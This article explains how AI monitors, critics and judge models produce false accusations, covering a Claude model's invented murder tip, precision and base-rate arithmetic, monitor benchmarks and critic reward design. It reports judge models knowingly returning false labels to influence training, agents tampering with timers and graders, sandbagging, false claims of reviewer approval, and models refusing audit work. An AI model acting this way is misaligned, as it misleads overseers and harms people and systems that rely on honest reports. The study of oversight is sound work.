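# AI overseers that fabricate evidence against the systems they monitor

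## What AI overseers do, and how an accusation can be false

An AI overseer is an AI model that checks another AI system and reports on it. Developers use overseers to read logs, review code and grade answers, because AI systems produce far more of all three than people can inspect. An overseer can miss real misconduct, or it can report misconduct or a mistake that never happened. Anyone who trusts such a false report may retrain, restrict or switch off a system that did nothing wrong.

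A well-documented case of an AI model making up testimony comes from outside oversight. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a public site about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message. The model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty. The page contained no description of a perpetrator.

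The tip went into the site's spam and never reached the police centre that vets such leads, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. Anthropic found the submission only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay they called unacceptable. Anthropic's disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists sending sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended action and rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

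Claude Haiku 4.5 invented eyewitness testimony that nobody had requested and sent it to people whose job is to act on such testimony. Overseers routinely write to the same kind of reader, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was not acting as one. Nobody had told it to watch or judge anyone, it named no suspect, and it had nothing obvious to gain.

### From the overseen system to the principal

Oversight involves three parties. The overseen system does the work. The overseer examines the work, or a log of it, and writes a report. The principal, a person or an organisation, decides how to respond to the report. An overseer can be a monitor, a critic or a judge model, and one model can do all three jobs.

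A monitor flags misconduct in actions or logs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how an AI lab monitors its own coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. An automated monitor reads the agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. A second stage discards the large majority of the monitor's flags and summarises the rest, so the lab evidently expects most flags not to deserve further attention.

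A critic points out faults in an output. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on AI code review, gives an example in which a programmer changes a few lines of Java so that the program looks up a user in the background instead of waiting for the answer. The changed lines don't build a database query, but the reviewing model warns that the change looks vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into such a query, and recommends a standard defence.

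*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge model as a function, R = P_θ(X, C). P is a language model with parameters θ, X is the set of samples to be judged, and C is the context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. The output, R, is an evaluation, which can be a score, a ranking, a choice of the best sample or a written rationale. Because R depends on C as well as X, the evaluation can change when the context changes, even if the work being judged stays the same.

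*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a judge model whose scores became a published finding about the system it oversaw. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states went through audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether Mythos had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The system card, the document Anthropic publishes alongside a new model, reported that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher.

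Other reports have quicker effects. In training, a judge model's verdict can serve as the reward or decide which examples the next model learns from. An accusation then pushes the system away from whatever it did, whether or not the accusation is true. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists these uses along with monitoring alerts and referral to human reviewers. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also runs classifiers that block actions by its most autonomous agents. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) considers stopping the agent's run, in one arrangement only when two different detectors flag the same step. Evaluation results take effect more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), they inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards go with it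 and what the next round of safety training should address. In several of these arrangements, no person reads the individual accusation, and the principal has decided in advance what a report will trigger.

### The parts of an accusation

An accusation consists of a verdict, stated reasons and cited evidence. In the Java review, the verdict is that the change is insecure, and the stated reason is that user input goes straight into a query. The cited evidence is a call to getUserId(), which is in the code and was there before the change. The evidence is genuine, but the reason is false, so the verdict is unsupported.

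The parts can go wrong separately, and the simplest fault is a wrong verdict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents behave when they meet boundaries such as a refused request or a planted instruction, used an automated checker to screen the results. Human review then rejected all 31 of the checker's raw findings as false alarms.

Invented reasons are harder to notice when the verdict is right. Suppose a program has a security hole, and a critic calls the program insecure but describes a different hole that does not exist. Anyone who scores only the critic's verdicts will count this as a success. But the programmer will try to fix the nonexistent hole and ship the program with the real one, and an AI system trained on the critique will learn to avoid the wrong thing.

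An overseer can also invent evidence by citing a document, log entry or observation that does not exist. *ConceptRM* (2026) lists made-up issue descriptions and phantom references among the typical errors of AI code review. It adds that models often present these errors in a persuasive, authoritative tone, so junior developers may accept them, while senior developers spend real effort proving them false. In the Philadelphia tip, the model likewise claimed to remember a person matching a description, but it had no such memory and the page gave no such description.

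Deliberate framing means knowingly accusing an innocent party. It differs from an honest mistake in what the overseer had concluded before writing the report, though the two reports may be identical. There is little direct evidence on whether AI models do this. Willison (2025) quotes the system card of Claude Haiku 4.5, which later wrote the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic had run scenarios that tried to get the model to frame someone for financial crimes. It withheld the full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do outside a test.

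### Error, bias and incentive

An overseer can make the same false accusation because of error, bias or strategic incentive. It may have misread a log, lost track of a long file or filled a gap with something plausible. A biased overseer's verdicts lean consistently in one direction for reasons unrelated to the case. Al Masoud and colleagues mention position bias, in which the order of the candidate answers affects the verdict regardless of their quality. A bias towards finding fault would similarly produce more accusations whether or not there was more misconduct. An overseer with a strategic incentive accuses because of what the accusation will bring about, as in economists' models of police officers who frame or extort people.

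The remedy depends on why the accusation is false. A second, independent overseer will catch many random errors, but few errors caused by a bias that both models share. If an overseer makes false accusations for gain, the principal has to examine what it stands to gain.

Lynch and colleagues provide the best evidence that a judge model's verdict can depend on how it expects the verdict to be used. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, either because the work would induce distress in AI models or because it would support mass surveillance. They asked judge models whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied a single sentence about what would happen to the labels.

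When the prompt stated that "non-compliant" transcripts would train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview returned the wrong label in 85.6% of its calls. The rate was 16.7% when the consequence was reversed, so that "compliant" transcripts became the negative examples, and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. At least some of the wrong labels were not misreadings. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered what that label would teach later models, and returned "compliant". A stricter definition of compliance and an explicit option to decline each sharply reduced the wrong labels, but several Claude judges still gave some when they could decline. Judges from other companies mislabelled far less often, in between 1.1% and 14.4%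 of calls in the original condition, but that comparison is weak because the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

All the wrong labels were lenient and protected a system that had disobeyed. The experiment could not have produced a false accusation, because none of the 18 transcripts showed an obedient system. Lynch and colleagues therefore demonstrated one ingredient of framing, which is that a judge can work out the true verdict and then return a different one for the sake of its effects. They did not test whether a judge would also do this to accuse an innocent system. That remains an inference, though it seems unwise to assume that judges would return false verdicts only to be lenient.

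### Counting false accusations

Four numbers describe how an overseer performs on a set of cases. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 sessions of a coding agent, and 100 of them contain real misconduct.

| | Monitor accuses | Monitor lets pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false accusation rate is the share of innocent cases that the overseer accuses, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of guilty cases that it lets pass, 20 of 100, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve real misconduct, 10%. Precision is the share of accusations that are true, 80 of 125, or 64%.

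People often confuse the false accusation rate with the share of accusations that are false. In the table these are 5% and 36%. Both count false accusations, but the first divides by the number of innocent cases and the second by the number of accusations. Precision, the share of accusations that are true, also depends on the base rate, so the same monitor can do well on one collection of sessions and badly on another. Base rates in real use may be well below 10%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitors in about as many.

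The false-positive rate also depends on whether a case is one step or a whole run. The detector in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* has a threshold that flags 5% of harmless steps, but an agent takes many steps in a run, and 59% of runs contained at least one flag. The 5% figure is useful for planning if a flag sends one step to a reviewer, but not if it stops the whole run.

"False positive" can have opposite meanings in different papers. In papers on monitoring, "positive" usually means that the monitor raised an alarm, so a false positive is a false accusation. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) follows this usage, and reports the rate of correct alerts alongside the rate of unnecessary ones, since a monitor can reduce its false alarms simply by raising fewer alarms of any kind. Papers on answer checking often use "positive" to mean "correct". In *Debate Helps Weak Judges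 Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and another criticises it before a judge decides. There, a false positive is the endorsement of a wrong answer and a false negative is a fabricated objection to a right one, so a reader who assumes the monitoring sense will read the results backwards.

Those results are evidence of leniency. For every pairing of models in the paper, judges endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections. On one set of visual puzzles, between 89% and 100% of the wrong endorsements occurred because the judge accepted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's own examples without trying the rule on the held-out test grid. The paper attributes wrong endorsements to judges doing too little work and wrong rejections to judges doing the wrong work. If that holds elsewhere, telling an overseer to try harder might reduce its misses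 without changing how often it makes false accusations.

### Hard and soft evidence

A principal who receives an accusation usually cannot tell whether error, bias or incentive lies behind it, but can examine the evidence. Hard evidence is something the principal can check and the accuser cannot make up, such as an input that crashes the program whenever anyone runs it. Soft evidence rests on the accuser's word, as in "I recall seeing someone." The form with that statement had no name or contact details, so the Philadelphia police could not have questioned the witness.

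Soft evidence does not become hard evidence when overseers agree on it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws with AI, describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the widely used encryption library OpenSSL had a padding oracle. This is a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt messages by watching how a system reacts to malformed ones. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The paper also reports that curl, an open-source data-transfer tool, permanently closed its program for rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions, which people had to read, drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

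Whether evidence is hard can depend on who holds the records. A quoted log line is hard if the principal has its own copy of the log, and soft if the overseer's transcription is the only record. The accused system may have less access to the records than the principal does. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies coding agents that are falsely accused when the evidence that would refute the accusation is outside the files they can open. Such an agent can see its own correct work and the reasons for it, but cannot prove the accuser wrong.

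## Why most accusations can be false when misconduct is rare

An overseer that seldom accuses innocent systems can still be wrong in most of its accusations. When misconduct is rare, innocent cases far outnumber guilty ones, so false accusations in a small share of the innocent cases can outnumber correct accusations in nearly all the guilty ones.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent 100,000 times and 1% of the runs contain misconduct. Its monitor misses 5% of the guilty runs and accuses 5% of the innocent ones. It therefore catches 950 of the 1,000 guilty runs and accuses 4,950 of the 99,000 innocent ones. Of the 5,900 accusations the principal receives, only 950, or 16%, are true.

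The general formula uses the base rate π, the miss rate m and the false accusation rate f:

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The numerator is the share of all runs that the monitor accuses correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it accuses wrongly. It is often easier to work with the ratio of true to false accusations:

true / false = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − m) / f]

In the example, the odds of guilt before any accusation are 1 to 99. The monitor accuses a guilty run 19 times as often as an innocent one, so an accusation raises the odds to 19 to 99, or roughly one true accusation for every five false ones. The accusation makes guilt 16 times as likely, but the run is still probably innocent.

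Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 guilty runs, its precision would rise only to 17%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 950 of them, it could falsely accuse at most about 106 of the 99,000 innocent runs. That rate, about 0.11%, is roughly 1/47 of the original 5%. The table gives the precision of a monitor that misses 5% of guilty runs, for several base rates and false accusation rates.

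| Base rate | 5% of innocent runs accused | 1% accused | 0.1% accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

The 2% row is close to the rate Zhang measured for severe evasion of monitors in real coding sessions. That category includes agents falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. More serious misconduct, such as deliberate sabotage, is presumably rarer, so it would belong further down the table.

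### The decision threshold

Many monitors give a suspicion score, and the false accusation rate depends partly on how high a score people choose to count as an accusation. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* gives this flexibility as a reason to prefer severity scores to yes-or-no verdicts, since a user can treat every score of 7 or more as a detection, or pick another cut-off.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, describes the choice of threshold. Scores for innocent runs cluster around one average, scores for guilty runs cluster around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. A threshold in the overlap misses some guilty runs and flags some innocent ones. Raising it reduces false accusations but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

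The theory measures two things separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so it describes how well the overseer can tell guilt from innocence. The criterion, c, describes where the overseer draws the line. A negative c means that it leans towards accusing. Both follow from the error rates:

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

c = −½[z(1 − m) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The monitor in the example has a d′ of 3.3, and its c is zero because its two error rates are equal.

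Suppose the principal wants 90% precision from that monitor and changes only the threshold. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the stricter threshold cuts false accusations to 57, but it also cuts correct ones to 516, so the monitor misses 48% of the guilty runs. Keeping the miss rate at 5% with a false accusation rate of 0.11% would require a d′ of about 4.7, and so a better overseer or better evidence.

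The right threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a run is guilty, given everything the monitor has seen. Accusing the run has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false accusation. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The principal should therefore accuse when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss

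If a miss and a false accusation do equal harm, the principal should accuse only when guilt is more likely than innocence. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the principal should act on any run with more than a 1 in 21 chance of guilt, and should expect many of the resulting accusations to be false. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that somebody set the threshold badly. But the harm from a false accusation depends on what it triggers. A threshold that makes sense when a flag takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time may be far too low when the same flag stops a run or feeds into training.

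### Error rates on agent transcripts

The 5% false alarm rate in the example is realistic. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, chose it for its own monitors because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. It tested the monitors on MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks.

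MALT focuses on two kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a task in an unintended way, and sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found 103 natural runs with reward hacking but none with severe sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. This produced 1,505 runs. Reviewers also confirmed 1,014 runs as benign.

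When 5% of benign runs were falsely accused, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In MALT, which has about three sandbagging runs for every two benign ones, about 96% of the sandbagging accusations would be true. If 1% of runs contained sandbagging, about 14% of the same monitor's accusations would be true. METR warns against reading the frequencies in MALT as base rates because its staff searched for suspicious runs.

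The monitors also missed obvious misconduct. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead replaced the clock so that the scorer would measure time as passing a thousand times more slowly. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

The monitors' scores in MALT show how hard it would be to reach a false accusation rate near 0.11%. The monitors scored transcripts from 0 to 10 but rarely used the values in between, although GPT-5 used them more than the others did. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 changes almost nothing, so the principal has little control over which transcripts are flagged.

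A false accusation rate as low as 0.11% is also hard to measure. A monitor with that rate would accuse about one of MALT's 1,014 confirmed benign runs, but could easily accuse none or three by chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is so low would take about 2,800 benign runs with no accusations. METR presumes that another 8,229 runs in MALT are benign, but estimates that 6% of them are mislabeled. A monitor that correctly accused the mislabeled runs would appear to have a false accusation rate more than fifty times the 0.11% target.

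The problem remains with newer auditors. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false accusation rate, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor detected a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that the work always passed.

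*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary from OpenTools, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so the improvement on 87% is not simply due to newer models. There are so few natural examples that selecting different runs can change the catch rate considerably.

OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches at scale, a precision of 40%. A monitor that caught 98% of misconduct and accused 5% of innocent runs would have that precision if slightly more than 3% of runs were guilty. If only 1% were guilty, its precision would be 17%.

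Two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's prompt so that the results would be comparable, and they suspect that different wording would have gotten the models to label the logs. A refusal neither accuses nor clears a run, so a principal whose software treats these refusals as clearances will miss every guilty run.

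### What makes an overseer readier to accuse

Some overseers catch more misconduct mainly because they accuse more often. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 cases, made up of 1,505 pairs of one benign and one misbehaving response to the same task. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, abandoning a right answer because of a misleading hint, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded. Because both responses in a pair address the same task, an overseer cannot do well simply by treating some topics as suspicious.

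Models with fewer misses tended to make more false accusations, with a correlation of −0.54. In Yang and colleagues' rankings of 22 models, GPT-5-Mini had the lowest miss rate but only the 19th-lowest false accusation rate. The open model GPT-oss-120b had the lowest false accusation rate and the 19th-lowest miss rate. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both. Because monitoring at scale is expensive, the researchers mostly chose models costing less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results provide little evidence about what the strongest models can do.

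Monitors can make more false accusations when they have to quote evidence. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that requested only a verdict with one that also required a category, a severity rating and exact quotations from the response. Three of the four models with detailed results made many more false accusations with the second prompt, even though it included instructions to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient.

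| Model | False accusation rate, verdict only | With quotations | Miss rate, verdict only | With quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 53% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36% | 58% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote. A quotation proves that the words are in the response, but the monitor still has to judge whether they amount to misconduct. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quoting, because the longer prompt also had the monitors look for "misbehavior-driven features that could degrade safety or reliability", a wider target than misbehaviour itself. Some of the accusations counted as false may also be fair. For part of the question-answering material, the "benign" response is the one that human raters preferred out of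 two, and both may be bad.

Training can make an overseer better at telling misconduct from innocent behavior, though apparently only in cases similar to its training examples. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero and its false accusation rate from 29% to 3%. But its miss rate for loophole-seeking in code rose from 49% to 86%. Training on hint-following in question answering reduced misses in almost every category, but the model then accused between 64% and 93% of innocent cases, depending on the category. A principal who looked only at misses would have considered this training a great success. Critics trained to find faults can develop a similar bias toward accusation.

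The overseen system's own account of its work can also move the threshold. Agents often submit an answer with a description of how they checked it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that confident descriptions made overseers more wary rather than lulling them, based on 4,551 judgments by five overseers on 19 tasks.

Each task was a request with several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of them or failed exactly one. The overseer saw a set of customer reviews, always including one that exposed any failure, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied whether the assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, or the same walkthrough plus a claim to have double-checked the requirement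 at issue. They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described.

The overseers caught almost every bad recommendation at every level, and 98% of the time they named the requirement it had actually failed. But without restaurant names on the reviews, the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59 and d′ from 2.42 to 2.66, so the overseers had become more suspicious without becoming less able to tell good from bad. The evidence that d′ was stable is weaker than it looks, because the overseers caught every bad recommendation at the higher levels, and estimates of d′ are imprecise when there are no misses to count.

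The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models. Qwen3-next-80B's rate of wrongly rejecting good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by only 8 and 11 points. Adding restaurant names to the reviews helped every overseer. It reduced Qwen's rate from 96% to 65% at the most elaborate level and eliminated the most common reason overseers gave for false rejections, that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Chen and colleagues let overseers only accept or reject, so rejecting a recommendation they could not verify was fairly reasonable. But even when every review named its restaurant, the three susceptible models still rejected more good work as the accounts grew longer. They often concluded that a restaurant had failed a requirement because no review confirmed that it had met it.

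The models' reported confidence did not always indicate when they were wrong. Qwen's averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, but Gemma 3's was nearly 16 points lower when it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that in 1,000 cases, half of them flawed, a detailed account prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false rejections, so it is worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. This threshold depends heavily on the share of cases that are flawed. If only 1% were flawed, the same error rates would produce 1,485 extra false rejections for each prevented miss, and a miss would have to be at least 1,485 times as harmful.

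These are restaurant recommendations with one obvious flaw each, and a longer account might well help an agent conceal a subtler flaw. Still, the result is awkward for developers who require detailed accounts from their agents for transparency, because with some overseers, an honest agent that documents its work thoroughly will face more accusations than one that submits only the answer.

### Many checks on one run

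All these rates concern a single judgment, but monitors often judge every step an agent takes. If the monitor accuses an innocent step with probability f, and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance that it accuses an innocent run of n steps at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor falsely flags 1% of steps, 39% of innocent 50-step runs will receive at least one flag. Suppose that 1% of runs are guilty and the monitor catches all of them. The principal will then see about 39,100 innocent runs flagged for every 1,000 guilty ones, so only 2.5% of flagged runs will be guilty. To falsely flag only 1% of whole 50-step runs, the monitor would need a false-flag rate of 0.02% per step.

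Real errors are not independent. A monitor that misreads an unusual but harmless tool on step 3 will probably misread it again on step 20, so false flags cluster in some runs. The share of flagged runs is therefore lower than the formula predicts for the same average error rate per step. Several flags on one run may also come from a single misunderstanding, and a principal who counts them as separate evidence will be too sure of the accusation.

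False accusations also accumulate over a system's working life. If its errors are independent, a monitor that accuses 5% of innocent runs has a 99% chance of accusing an innocent agent at least once in 100 runs. A past accusation is therefore almost no evidence against an agent. Comparing how often the monitor accuses that agent with how often it accuses agents known to be innocent gives much better evidence.

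### What a flood of alarms does to reviewers

If checking an accusation takes ten minutes, the 5,900 accusations in the original example take nearly 1,000 hours. The monitor saves the company's reviewers from reading all 100,000 runs, but five sixths of their remaining work is clearing runs that involved no misconduct. Chen and colleagues say this recreates the bottleneck that the automation was supposed to remove.

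The reviewers may also get worse at the job. In a blog post on human vigilance, Voss writes that 85% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false or require no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. Voss also describes a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and at least 30% when targets were rare, even when the experimenters had warned them about the effect.

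If reviewers of AI logs missed 30% of the true accusations, the company would confirm 665 of its 1,000 guilty runs, down from the 950 its monitor caught. If they also upheld 5% of the false accusations, they would confirm about 250 innocent runs, and 27% of all confirmed cases would be false. These rates are borrowed and assumed, and reviewing a log is quite unlike scanning an image. But they show why the monitor's precision still matters when humans review its accusations.

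The monitor helps counter Wolfe's effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, because misconduct is much more common in the reviewers' queue than in the raw logs. One accusation in six is true, whereas only one run in a hundred involves misconduct, though this benefit shrinks as the monitor's precision falls.

Principals can also reduce the work each check takes. NIST, the US standards institute, found it useful to have reviewer models list the numbers of the messages a person should read, and to store the human verdicts for later validation. It also combined scores from several reviewer models to reduce the effect of occasional errors.

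Checking accusations does nothing about misses, because nobody checks the runs that the monitor lets pass. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took part. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That bias makes a monitor more likely to clear agents that misbehaved, and reviewing its accusations would not reveal the problem.

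### Uses for an imprecise overseer

A precision of 16% is too low if each accusation leads straight to punishment, but it is acceptable for choosing which runs to read first. A reviewer who opens accused runs finds misconduct 16 times as often as one who opens runs at random, and a researcher who wants examples to study may not mind discarding five false accusations for each real example.

Hall and Thompson reach a similar conclusion. They consider current auditors unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. A principal can make such an estimate without knowing which accusations are true. If the monitor accuses a share q of all runs, then

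π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the example q is 5.9%, and the formula correctly returns a base rate of 1%.

The method is unreliable when misconduct is rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. Suppose the principal had measured the 5% false accusation rate on 1,014 benign runs, as many as METR confirmed by hand. Chance alone would make that figure uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. The estimated base rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.4%, too wide a range to tell whether it is nearer 0.5% or 2%.

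Checking a random sample of the accusations works better. If reviewers examined 500 of the 5,900 and found 16% of them true, they could estimate that about 950 of all the accusations were true, give or take 190. Adjusting for the 5% of guilty runs that the monitor misses would put the base rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Reading the sample would take about 83 hours. The adjustment still depends on knowing the miss rate, and the principal can only guess at that rate for misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

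An imprecise monitor can also compare two systems. If its error rates are the same for both, the false accusations cancel out, and the system with more accusations misbehaves more. Chen and colleagues' results show how the error rates can differ. A susceptible overseer will accuse two equally honest agents different numbers of times if one describes its work in more detail.

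## How training and bias lead critics and judges to invent faults

Developers train many critics by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a reward determines which kinds become more common. A critic trained this way can learn to invent faults, even though nobody wanted it to, when the reward is the same for real and invented faults or when rejecting work is rewarded more than judging it correctly.

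To train a critic, the developer collects pieces of work, such as proofs or programs, and establishes which of them are faulty. The critic writes several reviews of each piece, and a program or another model assigns every review a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the critic so that reviews with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Two reviews with equal rewards are reinforced equally, even if one describes a real fault and the other an invented one, so a critic can learn to invent faults even when doing so brings no more reward than reporting real ones.

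### Rewards for the verdict alone

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a verifier, an overseer that both criticises and scores, for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model attempt the proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to write an analysis of each proof's problems and then give its own score. Its reward was

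R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero in step 7, and the mathematicians gave it a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, whether it finds the division or overlooks it and objects to a valid inequality in step 3. Shao and colleagues identified this as a critical weakness of their first design.

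The same reward can also favour inventing faults outright. Suppose a verifier finds nothing wrong with a proof, but 70% of proofs like it have a fatal flaw and the rest are correct. A score of 0 earns 0.7 on average, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a score of 1 earns 0.3. The verifier therefore does best by rejecting the proof, and must then write an analysis to accompany the rejection even though it has found no flaw.

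DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier. Mathematicians read the first verifier's analyses and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults it named existed and justified its verdict. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to predict these quality scores, then continued training the verifier with the second model's rating as an extra factor in the reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

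Because the factors are multiplied, a correct verdict now earns little reward if the meta-verifier rejects the reasons given for it. The verifier that objected to step 3 would lose most or all of its reward.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Anyone who had tested only the accuracy of the scores would have found no difference between the two versions.

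The improvement to 0.96 may be somewhat overstated. The meta-verifier produced that figure, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from it, so some of the gain could come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly but a mathematician would reject. The meta-verifier was also trained with the same kind of reward as the original verifier, which depended on matching the experts' quality score and ignored the reasons given. In principle, the meta-verifier could therefore invent faults in a good analysis.

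Shao and colleagues reply that checking a named fault is easier than finding one, and their later training relied on this. The verifier wrote many analyses of each new proof, and several meta-verifications examined every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score only if a majority vote upheld enough of those analyses. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

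Other developers have since adopted the idea. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extended it to overseers that check images, and got better results when the overseer drew a box around the alleged fault than when it described the fault in words. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains its proof verifier with a meta-verifier, but accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. This rule catches subtle errors but also rejects more correct proofs. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs and the errors were independent, the eight together would reject 34% of them.

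Selecting critiques by verdict leaves many bad reasons in a critic's training data. For *Critique to Verify* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues had a small model write critiques of solutions to maths problems and kept only those that reached the right verdict. People checked 30 critiques from each of two such collections and found the content accurate in 80% of one sample and 77% of the other. These samples are small, but they suggest that roughly a fifth of the critiques reached the right verdict with faulty reasoning, which a critic trained on them will learn to repeat.

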